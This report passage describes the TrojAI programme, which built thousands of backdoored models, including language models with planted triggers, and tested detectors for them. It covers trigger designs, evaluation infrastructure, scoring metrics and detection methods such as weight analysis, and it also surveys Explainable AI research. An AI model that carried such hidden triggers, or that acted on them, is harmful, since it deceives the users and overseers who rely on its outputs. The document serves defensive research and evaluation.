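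According to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, one of the laboratory's researchers needed only hours to train a backdoor into a popular vision network, which then labelled anyone wearing the trigger as a teddy bear. APL also wrote software for producing trojaned models in bulk. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) explain that the user chooses a trigger, the share of the training data to poison, the type of network and the number of models, and the software then produces the models. When they tried a well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, on a batch of trojaned models that read handwritten digits, it flagged only about 18% of them.

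The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, studied less common kinds of trojan. Its researchers wrote the final report's sections on planting a trojan by editing a language model's weights directly, and on trojans that work only some of the time.

Little about Sandia's work is public. In *TrojAI Alternate Analysis*, Balakrishnan and Lakkur investigated why the performers had struggled with a March 2024 round on botnet traffic, the messages between hijacked computers and whoever controls them.

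The final report by Reese and colleagues has 36 authors from the evaluators (12 from APL, 11 from NIST, seven from Sandia and six from the SEI) and 33 from the performers. Testing was clearly a large part of the programme, although IARPA has not published what it cost.

### From a team's computer to the leaderboard

One of the last rounds, from December 2024, shows how the test worked. NIST's *cyber-git-dec2024* describes models that read code newly added to a software project and estimate how much of it will still be there a month later, as a rough measure of its quality. The trojan makes poor code look good, which could help a malicious insider avoid a careful review. A team's detector for this round went through these steps:

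1. The team packages the detector in a container, a single file that includes all the software the detector needs and should run the same way on any machine.
2. The team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST. NIST ignores files from unregistered accounts, and uses the file's name to tell which round and which set of models it is for.
3. NIST's software checks for new files about every ten minutes. NIST's security policy bars incoming connections, so its machine has to fetch the container itself.
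4. The software copies the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of the hardware, and cuts off its network connection. It also copies in the hidden models, but leaves out the files that would give away the answers.
5. The detector examines each model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. In this round it had 15 minutes per model, or up to 15 hours for the 60 models in the test set.
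6. NIST's software calculates the scores and updates the public leaderboard. It sends the detailed logs only to the team.

NIST ran other people's containers on government computers without inspecting them. The containers had no network connection, so their code could not attack other machines or send the hidden models to its developers.

The 15 minutes per model was about ten times as long as the 1,000 models a day requested in IARPA's first draft would have allowed. The models had also become much larger. This round's models used a language model with seven billion parameters to read the code.

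Teams shared a small amount of hardware. NIST began with six virtual machines, each with its own graphics processor. Four ran full evaluations, and the other two ran a quick "smoke test" to check that a container worked at all. NIST's *System Architecture* later lists four machines, three of them for full evaluations, probably because NIST had replaced the six processors with four newer ones. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, depending on the queue.

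### Why teams could not take the test home

NIST kept the test models hidden from the teams. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the models out for teams to return answers would have let researchers intervene by hand, and perhaps solve some cases themselves. The programme's rules required detectors to work without human help. Hiding the models also stopped teams from studying the models' inputs and outputs to learn which triggers the evaluators had used.

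The disadvantage was that research groups had to do a lot of engineering. Academic code often works only while its author is there to restart it or correct a setting, but in TrojAI it had to run unattended on someone else's machine. If a container failed to start, the team might wait ten minutes for NIST's software to pick it up and another ten for the error to appear, plus the time to upload and run it.

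NIST tried to reduce the burden with example code that teams could adapt and with the smoke test, which in the December 2024 round used one clean and one trojaned model from the training set. Software versions still caused trouble. *Testing Model Versioning on STS* (2020), a notice from August of that year, asked the performers to resubmit their first-round detectors with a newer version of PyTorch, the library that ran the models, so everyone could confirm the versions matched.

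Official entries also had to include a way to retrain the detector on new models, so that the software would be useful after the programme. Teams could try out an idea before doing all the engineering by submitting to a development queue, which did not have this requirement. It used the same hidden models but did not count towards the official results.

These demands probably favoured teams with software engineers or experienced students. A low score could mean that the idea was poor or that the team had failed to turn it into reliable software.

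### Training, test and holdout sets

For most rounds, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. Teams received the training set, with labels showing which models contained trojans, to develop their detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's machines and determined the official scores. The holdout set also stayed hidden, and NIST used it to check whether a good test score was genuine.

This check mattered because teams could submit to the same test set repeatedly. A team that kept only the changes that raised its score could gradually fit its detector to the models in that set without seeing them.

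*TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a NIST notice to entrants, gives the holdout results for the five detectors that had met the first round's target on the test set. Three met it again and two did not. NIST concluded that the entrants as a group had not overfitted. The two failures may have been due to chance, because the holdout set had only 100 models and the margins of error were about as large as the differences between passing and failing.

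In later image and text rounds, NIST tested detectors on the holdout set if they came reasonably close to the target. It then began keeping old rounds open to new entries, and ran this test only when the evaluators asked for it. Five of the later data sets, including all three for large language models, had no holdout set.

The evaluators deliberately made the training sets smaller over time:

| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
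|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment of reviews, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Repair of large language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | None |

With 1,000 labelled examples, a team can train a classifier to recognise how these trojaned models differ from the clean ones. A real buyer is unlikely to have such a collection, and may have only the model being checked. Smaller training sets therefore made the test more realistic and favoured more general methods. For large language models, cost was probably another reason to use smaller sets. The sets did not shrink steadily, as the March 2024 round on botnet traffic had 384 training models, eight times as many as a similar round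 a month earlier.

NIST released the hidden models from the first round after it ended, and all three sets from the December 2024 round are now public. Later research uses the released TrojAI models as a benchmark. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, compares detectors by accuracy and time per model. Such comparisons are useful but no longer blind, because anyone can look up which models contain trojans.

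### How the evaluators made 19,264 models

Across all the rounds, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the three sets, about half of them trojaned.

| Kind of AI | Data sets | Models | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging reviews | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 GB |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 GB |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 GB |
| Simulated agents | 4 | 1,912 | 61 GB |
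| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 GB |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 GB |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | 3,259 GB |

Large language models made up 1% of the models but took up a quarter of the storage. The evaluators could produce hundreds of small malware screeners for a single round, but two of the three language-model rounds had fewer than 25 models each. The results for language models, the most widely used kind of AI, are therefore based on the fewest examples.

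For the early image rounds, the evaluators pasted invented traffic signs onto photographs of streets. To make a trojaned model, they put a trigger, such as a coloured polygon, on some pictures of one sign and gave them a false label. They also put the trigger on other signs but left those labels correct, because the model might otherwise have learned to give the false label to any sign with the trigger.

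Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a single model could contain up to four triggers. Others changed the colour of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, which defeated detectors that assumed a trigger was a small patch.

The evaluators adapted the method to other kinds of AI. A trojan in an object detector could make it miss one zebra in a herd. In a simple game, an agent normally crossed a grid to reach a green square while avoiding lava. Training had rewarded the trojaned version for stepping into the lava whenever it saw the trigger.

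The first trojans in large language models were too easy to find. The evaluators had trained the models on fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a trojaned model given the first word would supply the rest. For later models, the evaluators kept a fixed trigger but trained a more flexible response. One model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to the question.

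The way the evaluators trained a model also affected which detectors worked. They preferred to train each model from scratch, starting from random weights, so that even the clean models differed greatly. These differences made weight analysis harder, because it looks for unusual statistics in the weights. Large language models were too expensive to train from scratch, so the evaluators fine-tuned published ones, training them a little further. A detector could then compare the fine-tuned weights with the original model's. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked well on fine-tuned models, whereas trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off the trojan, did better on models trained from scratch.

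### Weak trojans left out of the test

The evaluators used a trojaned model only if it did its normal job well and its trigger worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. SIGNAL Media reports that Reese estimated 90% to 95% for some of the models.

The evaluators had 28,235 models left over from ten rounds, in addition to those in the three sets. Some were spares, and others did not meet the conditions. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) makes these leftover models public with a warning about their quality.

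An attacker might accept a trojan that works only some of the time if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly. SEI researchers therefore tested the performers' detectors on leftover models whose triggers were less reliable. In the 2023 question-answering round, the detectors did almost as well on these models as on the official ones. In the April 2024 language-model round, the four best detectors had separated the official clean and trojaned models perfectly, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on models with less reliable triggers. That experiment used only 12 language models, but it suggests that the official round made some detectors look more dependable than they were.

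### Errors that look like trojans

When a small patch makes a model misread a sign, a detector can't easily tell whether the cause is a planted trigger, bad training, or an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness nobody planted.

Besides training the models to be accurate, the evaluators used adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs until it learns to resist them. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) describes a training set of 1,008 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, all trained this way. If a patch still fooled such a model, the cause was more likely to be a planted trojan.

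These measures helped, but performers still had to add their own filters to remove false alarms. Reese and colleagues also found that false alarms sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training a clean model had received, so this remedy may itself have left clues in the models. Some clean models had natural weaknesses that behaved much like planted trojans.

According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, a software bug left four models in the first training set labelled as trojaned although they contained no trigger. The first test set had a similar bug. A detector that correctly called such a model clean would have been marked wrong, and under the scoring rule of the time, a single confident answer marked wrong could worsen its score considerably.

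### Why confident mistakes cost so much

The original main metric was cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. The detector's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

If a detector gives a trojaned model a 0.9 probability of containing a trojan, the penalty is about 0.11. If it gives a clean model the same probability, the penalty is 2.3, because the correct answer received a probability of only 0.1. A wrong answer at 0.99 has a penalty of 4.6, twice as large, although both wrong answers lead to the same decision. A wrong answer at exactly 1 would have an infinite penalty.

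To meet the target in the first and third rounds, a detector needed an average cross-entropy loss below 0.3465. A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of containing a trojan scores 0.693, so NIST probably set the target at half that.

The table shows what happens to a detector that is right nine times in ten, depending on how confident its answers are.

| Answers | Average cross-entropy | Below 0.3465? |
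|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.47 | No |
| Always 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Always 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 | No |

The detector makes the same nine correct decisions in each row, but it passes only when its confidence matches its actual success rate. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, for example by lowering every probability above 0.9 to 0.9. This could make a failing detector pass even though it found no more trojans than before.

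A buyer should know whether a warning is 60% or 99% certain, so accurate probabilities are useful. But Reese and colleagues found that teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities when many of the detectors already made reasonably good decisions. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric for detection instead.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three trojaned models 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three clean ones 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the ROC-AUC is 1 because every trojaned model ranks above every clean one. But the cross-entropy is 0.61, which would have been far too high to pass the first round.

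This example also shows the weakness of the new metric, ROC-AUC, which does not show where to set the threshold for rejecting a model. A buyer who rejected only models scoring above 0.5 would accept all three trojaned ones. To use the detector properly, the buyer would need a threshold between 0.20 and 0.30. Finding it requires known examples, and the programme was teaching teams to work without them.

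NIST had published ROC-AUC alongside cross-entropy since the first round, so the change was less sudden than it may appear. Reese and colleagues write in their conclusions that the programme came to focus on both. They do not date the change, so anyone comparing scores from different years needs to check which metric each round used. NIST's *Results* also warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the data set used to produce it and does not measure a detector's general quality.

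### Scoring a repaired model

NIST tested mitigation differently because the performer's software returned an altered model instead of a probability. NIST gave the software a model, sometimes with a few example inputs, and the software tried to remove any trojan. NIST then ran the altered model on clean inputs and on inputs containing the trigger.

The main metric, fidelity, is the share of the attack's success that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that survived. For example, if a trigger worked 90% of the time before the repair and 30% afterwards, the repair removed two-thirds of the attack's success. If accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the model kept 95% of its accuracy. Fidelity is then 0.667 × 0.95, or about 0.63.

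Multiplying the two numbers penalises a repair that removes the trojan by ruining the model. For large language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the October 2024 repair round, one entry reduced the attack's success rate to about 41%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but its average MMLU score was 0.25, equivalent to guessing among four options, and its fidelity was 0.30. The leading entry left the attack working 66% of the time but kept an MMLU score of 0.58, and its fidelity was 0.52.

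Repairs with different flaws can still get the same fidelity score. A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.51 would also score about 0.63. A hospital might prefer that repair to one that left the trigger working 30% of the time, or might find both unacceptable. The leaderboard therefore also displayed the separate measures, including how much the repair had damaged models that never had a trojan.

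### How independent were the evaluators?

The evaluators were largely independent of the performers in scoring. None of the four evaluators worked under a prime contractor. A program calculated the results from hidden models, so evaluators could not easily favor a team whose idea they liked. The leaderboard was public throughout, whereas SIGNAL Media reported that the final report might not be released, though it later was. NIST also published the code for its test system, so outsiders could see how it worked.

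NIST and its partners did more than score the detectors. They designed the trojans, decided which models were good enough to use, changed the metric and studied why some detectors had failed. NIST staff also published their own detectors, including one by Peter Bajcsy and Michael Majurski intended as a baseline for TrojAI. None of this is evidence of bias towards a particular team, but the same group both designed the test and judged whether it was a good one.

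There were practical reasons to combine these jobs. The people who made the models knew exactly how they differed, which helped them work out what caused a detector's errors. They could also correct a bad test quickly, as they did when the early language-model triggers were too easy to spot. A separate group would have needed the same records and a lot of computing power to repeat the work.

The evaluators wrote the final report's chapters on testing and on the analysis of the detectors, while the performers described their own methods. The report's general statements that TrojAI succeeded therefore come from people who had worked on the programme or managed it. The leaderboard scores are stronger evidence, because the teams could not choose the test models or score their own detectors.

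Outside researchers can now check many of those scores by running detectors on the released models. It is harder to check whether the evaluators' trojans resemble a real attacker's, because TrojAI built its own examples and had no collection of trojans found in use.

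## What research came from the mix of Explainable AI teams?

The Explainable AI teams produced several methods that researchers still use, careful experiments on how people understand machines, and a public software toolkit. University groups did most of the best-documented research, sometimes working under a contractor. The longest-lasting software came from a university and a company on the same team.

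### Finding the pixels that matter

Researchers at Boston University, a partner on the Berkeley team, developed a way to explain an image classifier without looking inside it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a classifier that found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The method produced a saliency map, a picture coloured by how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The map showed that the classifier had mistaken the one black sheep for a cow, perhaps because its training data contained few black sheep.

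RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It works as follows:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 squares, and black out each square with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to cover the photograph, blur its edges and shift it by a random amount. Sharp edges could confuse the classifier.
3. Lay this mask over the photograph and record the probability that the classifier gives to "cow".
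4. Repeat with thousands of masks.
5. For each pixel, average the classifier's probabilities over the masks that left the pixel visible.

Suppose the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 whenever the black sheep is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden. The sheep's pixels then score 0.8. A patch of grass is visible equally often with and without the sheep, so it scores about 0.45.

To test a map, the researchers deleted pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. An accurate map makes confidence fall quickly, which gives a low score. With one standard network, RISE scored 0.108. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.123, and LIME, the method from Marco Ribeiro's group that DARPA had cited in its call, scored 0.122. Gunning and Aha list Grad-CAM among the Raytheon BBN team's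 techniques, so this was a rare direct comparison between methods from two of the programme's teams.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately kept people out of this test because a person asked to mark the evidence for "car" would outline the car, while a classifier may rely partly on the road. Comparing maps with human outlines would penalise a map that correctly highlighted the road. This reasoning is sound, but it fits poorly with DARPA's view that an explanation is only as good as the help it gives a user. The deletion test can show that a map is faithful to the classifier, but not that an analyst would learn anything from it.

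RISE is also slow. It needed 8,000 runs of that network to explain one picture, and some of its maps were noisy. Its great advantage is that it works with any image classifier. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, still covers it.

### Teaching people to predict the machine

The Rutgers team did test such maps on people. Its method, Bayesian teaching, treats an explanation as a lesson. The software simulates a learner, tries many sets of training images on it, and picks a set that would lead the learner to the classifier's answer. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues also applied this idea to single pixels. The result was mathematically equivalent to RISE, except in how they generated the masks.

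In their experiment, 631 online workers each saw 150 images and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen, such as "barn" or "flagpole". The researchers had selected many of the classifier's mistakes, so it was wrong on two-thirds of the images. Some participants saw four example images and saliency maps, while a control group saw only the image and the two labels.

| Images | Correct guesses without explanations | Correct guesses with examples and maps |
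|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they would. Explanations made them more likely to notice its mistakes, but also to doubt its correct answers. The saliency maps mainly helped people spot errors, whereas well-chosen examples helped them recognise when the classifier was right, especially in unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of dog.

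The overall gain of five points depends on the classifier being wrong unusually often. If the success rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would stop helping overall once the classifier was right more than about 64% of the time. At 90%, they would lower people's overall score by four to five points. They could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a needless check, as it might for an intelligence analyst.

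### Explaining why an agent made its move

Oregon State studied agents that learn by trial and error. The agent estimates the total future score for each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. People can't see from the total why one action beats another, so the team trained the agent to predict six parts of the score separately, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The parts add up to the total, and the software displays them as bars.

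Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested these bars on 124 people, nearly all students, none of whom had studied computer science or AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The researchers made the maps by altering one feature of the game at a time, such as by turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed.

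Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly better on these descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The eight participants who noticed this had all seen the bars.

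The study gives less support to the idea that explanations help people predict what an agent will do. How well participants predicted its next move varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. The team hoped to help test pilots, for whom prediction would matter more than a good description.

### Looking inside the network

The two contractor-led teams tried to connect a network's internal workings to ideas that people use. Raytheon BBN's system, EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), answered questions about images. If it had matched some artificial neurons to wheels and handlebars, it could give those parts as its reason for identifying an object as a bicycle. It also showed users the relevant part of the image, similar cases from the training data, and its reasons for rejecting other answers.

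Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a partner on that team, had developed a way to find such neurons. They published the first version, *Network Dissection* (2017), a month before the programme's research began, so the basic idea did not come from the programme. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues list network dissection among the techniques the teams explored.

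The method takes one unit, or artificial neuron, and finds the parts of many images where the unit responds most strongly. It compares these with the parts that show a known concept, such as an aeroplane, and calculates a score by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover together. It then labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested what units do by switching some of them off in a 512-unit layer of a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the 20 most important units cut the network's accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy across all scenes barely changed.

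*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that the labels are weak. Even the best published examples overlapped with their concept by only 30%, and in one well-known network, about three-quarters of the concepts matched no unit. The paper also objects that a match doesn't show what a unit does. The switching-off experiment only partly answers this objection, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and then looked at their labels. Removing every "snow" unit and seeing what the network could no longer do would be stronger evidence.

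They came closer to that test with a network that generates pictures. Switching off 20 units linked to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches. Switching on 20 units linked to doors added doors to buildings, but not to the sky.

Charles River Analytics built a system called CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning). A user names concepts that matter in the task, and the software looks for them inside the trained network. It then adds or removes each concept, records how the output changes, and fits a causal model to the results. Finally, it turns that model into a narrative that explains the main influences on a decision. The method resembles Bau's experiments, but adds an explanation for people with no experience of neural networks.

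Gunning and Aha report that CAMEL worked with a pedestrian detector and the Atari game Amidar, but they describe demonstrations rather than measured results. There is therefore less public evidence for CAMEL's explanations than for the university methods, although the idea may be just as good.

### The toolkit and where it went

Kitware, the company on the Berkeley team, built the first version of the programme's public toolkit, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), in a one-year project after the main programme. XAITK combines a searchable collection of separate contributions with a common software framework, according to its home page. The journal *Applied AI Letters* published a 2021 special issue on the programme that included the managers' retrospective.

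Kitware has continued to develop xaitk-saliency, the part of the toolkit that makes saliency maps. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and two colleagues, all of whom worked at Kitware, introduced the package to other researchers. The package covers image classifiers, object detectors, software that compares images, and game-playing agents. XAITK's *Implementations* lists RISE and two descendants, D-RISE for object detectors and MC-RISE, alongside simpler methods that slide a patch across the image. All the package's complete tools for explaining image models treat the model as a black box. The package is useful, but it covers only a small part of what eleven teams tried.

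The Pentagon has funded the toolkit since the programme ended. Kitware first discussed it with the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, and later won a $1.7 million contract to develop testing software. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a further $2.2 million to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how well vision models perform under changed conditions, such as altered images.

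Both contracts belong to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing military AI. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), lists the toolkit as a test tool.

This is the clearest documented military use of the programme's research, but the users are people who test AI models. No public account describes an analyst or drone operator using the toolkit on a mission. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) says that the second contract would support efforts to move the tools into "more operational environments", which suggests that the tools had not got far into such settings by then. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes an Army-funded research project with Kitware, which also builds on the toolkit.

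The saliency package was probably still maintained in 2026. DepScope's *xaitk-saliency*, an entry in a software index, lists version 0.14.2 and an update date of 10 February 2026, though that may be when the index refreshed its record. The entry also lists 21 versions but only one maintainer, and scores the package 0 out of 20 for popularity, which may not reflect use inside the Pentagon. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* still offers the toolkit, along with a newer one for generative AI.

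OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* explains that a reasonable map of one image may take 1,000 masks or more, and that somebody must still interpret it. It recommends that testers choose a few interesting images, such as those on which two models disagree. A tester can do this after a failure, but an analyst working through thousands of recommendations could not do it for each one.

### Did the type of institution matter?

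Gunning and Aha cite papers for most of the teams in their 2019 overview. Counting only those dated 2017 or 2018, when the programme could have supported them, gives these totals:

| Type of team lead | Teams | Papers cited | Papers per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Contractor | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent or corporate laboratory | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |

University teams lead with 15 papers, but six of those are from Berkeley. Four of the laboratories' five papers are essays by the psychologists at IHMC. Among the learner teams, the two laboratories average the same number of papers as the two contractors. The sample is small, covers less than half of the programme, and includes only papers the managers chose to cite, so it can't support a ranking.

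Counting acknowledgements would cause other problems. RISE acknowledges partial support from the programme, so it is unclear how much of the work DARPA paid for. Network dissection began before the programme and continued during it. Counting by team lead would also attribute research done at MIT to Raytheon BBN.

Citation counts would be a better measure of each project's audience than of its value to DARPA. They favour methods such as RISE, which many researchers can apply to public data, over systems such as PARC's, which explains a simulated drone to its operator. A company may also put its effort into software or reports that few academics cite.

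For user studies, a team's skills seem to have mattered more than its type of institution. Oregon State and Rutgers both had expertise in studying people as well as in algorithms, and they ran experiments that could show where their explanations failed. SRI, an independent laboratory, also tested its explanations on people. Gunning and Aha report, without giving a figure, that these explanations substantially improved performance.

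Boston University invented RISE, but university software can lose its maintainers when students graduate and academics move on to new papers. Kitware's business is open-source software, and it had customers who would pay for upkeep. This case supports pairing a university with a software company if the agency wants to use the results years later, though one case cannot prove that every team needs one.

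### Interpretability outside the programme

While DARPA's teams worked on explanations for users, other researchers studied how networks compute their answers. This field, often called mechanistic interpretability, grew mainly at AI companies and in independent groups. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described how an image network combines detectors for parts such as wheels and windows into a detector for cars. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where researchers turned to language models.

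A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which limits network dissection and was also a problem for researchers at Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity of many neurons into a larger number of simpler features. In 2024 they found millions of features in one of the company's models. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers. By 2025 they were tracing how features affect one another between a question and its answer.

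The MIT research is the closest link between the DARPA programme and the study of language models' internals. Researchers at MIT also looked for human concepts inside a network and tested them by switching parts of it on and off. David Bau later started a group in this field at Northeastern University. RISE has much less in common with the field because it doesn't use the model's internals.

Mechanistic interpretability also differs from Explainable AI in its intended users, who are mostly researchers and developers rather than end users. Its researchers usually test a claim by changing the model and watching its behaviour, and they rarely run the kind of user study that DARPA required. A feature that predicts a model's behaviour well may still mean nothing to the person who has to act on the model's advice.

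By 2026, mechanistic interpretability was the more active approach to understanding large language models. Its researchers still had no complete account of how any large model works, and they disagreed about whether neurons or learned features are the better unit to study. Large language models had hardly featured in DARPA's plans, and with no large AI company among its teams, the programme had little access to the models that would soon matter most. Its experiments are still relevant because someone has to understand an account of a model's internals, however accurate, before it can improve a decision.

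### Three objections to the programme's approach

Saliency maps can look convincing when they are wrong. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks, which destroyed what the networks had learned, and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps must have reflected the picture more than the network's reasoning. RISE is less exposed to this problem because it builds each map from the classifier's outputs, but those outputs are for partly hidden photographs, which are unusual inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. OpenTeams adds that white masks could resemble a white target.

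People can also misread an accurate explanation. Oregon State told its participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is close to the comparison with human attention that IHMC's Robert Hoffman had warned against. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* reports two experiments outside the programme on software that predicted salaries. People who learned how a prediction would change if a fact about a person were different became more inclined to believe that the fact caused the salary, though the software had found only a correlation. Charles River's causal stories could have the same effect, since what causes the model's answer need not cause anything in the world.

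These are mainly criticisms of the performers' methods, and some performers took them seriously. Boston University tested whether its saliency maps were faithful to the classifier, and Rutgers reported that explanations made people doubt correct answers. Neither result shows that saliency maps are safe for untrained users.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more basic objection in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models that people can understand. A simplified explanation cannot match the original model in every case, or it would be the same model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%. Rudin also argued that simple models are often as accurate as black boxes on well-organised data such as criminal or medical records, so users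 may be accepting this risk without gaining any accuracy.

This criticism applies to the goal DARPA set, which assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. DARPA did leave room for Rudin's approach, as it cited rule-based models she had helped develop and funded the University of Texas at Dallas to work on readable models. It could also reply that many of its problems involved images and video, where a short list of rules over pixels would be useless. That is a good reason to fund both approaches, but not to prefer an explained black box where a readable model works equally well.

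Tim Miller, who studies explanation in AI, and two colleagues objected in 2017 that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves and ignoring what psychologists knew about other people. DARPA had a strong answer because its programme included a psychology team, with which Miller co-wrote an essay in 2018, and required user tests. Oregon State excluded computer science students from its user tests, which is the sort of precaution Miller wanted.

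His objection applies better to some of the performers and to what happened after the programme. The teams mostly tested their systems on students and online workers, not analysts. Kitware then developed the toolkit for people who test AI models, who are much closer to developers than to the end users DARPA had in mind.

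## What research came from the mix of TrojAI teams?

TrojAI's teams converged on two ways of detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters, while trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan. A group based at Purdue University had the best single detector in most of the early rounds. Combining detectors from several teams often worked better than using any one detector. No team found a method that worked on every kind of model, and the programme tested very few large language models.

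### Weight analysis

One of the simplest methods came from the San Diego group on Arm's team. It looks for universal trojans, which send any input containing the trigger to one target class. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to classify every sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The network's last layer has a row of weights for each kind of sign. To score each kind, the network multiplies the features it has found in the picture by the weights in that row and adds up the results. In most networks, these features cannot be negative. The speed limit row therefore tends to gain unusually large positive weights, because its score has to be the highest whenever the yellow square is present, whatever else is in the picture.

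Reese and colleagues describe a quick test for this:

1. Add up the weights in each row.
2. Take the gap between the largest total and the next largest, and divide it by the difference between the largest and smallest totals. This is Dixon's Q-test, a standard way to check for a single outlier.
3. Flag the model if the result is above a threshold, which the researchers can set using models they already know to be clean or trojaned.

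If the largest total is 4, the next is 2 and the smallest is 1, the result is about 0.67. If the largest is 2.2 and the others stay the same, the result is about 0.17. The test is very fast because the software never has to show the network a picture. But it may miss a trojan that affects only stop signs, because that trojan has less effect on the speed limit row.

ICSI used many more statistics. For each layer, its software recorded figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and measures of the layer's overall structure. ICSI then trained an ordinary classifier to recognise the combinations associated with trojans. Reese and colleagues report its scores for seven rounds as ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. ICSI scored 0.99 in three rounds and 0.95 in two more, but only 0.75 in an object detection round and 0.72 in a network traffic round. In one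 malware round, its software checked all the models in about ten minutes.

Weight analysis is especially hard for models trained from scratch, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Comparing two such models weight by weight is therefore almost meaningless. Models fine-tuned from the same published model mostly keep its neuron order, so a detector can compare their weights directly.

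An experiment with a simple linear classifier shows how much the order of a network's weights matters. The classifier scored between 0.96 and 1 on three types of fine-tuned image network, and between 0.44 and 1 on four sets of networks that an outside competition had trained from scratch. Sorting the weights by size, which removed their original order, raised the lowest score to 0.90. But sorting also discards useful information when the order does match across networks, and it cut the score on one type of fine-tuned network from 1 to 0.80.

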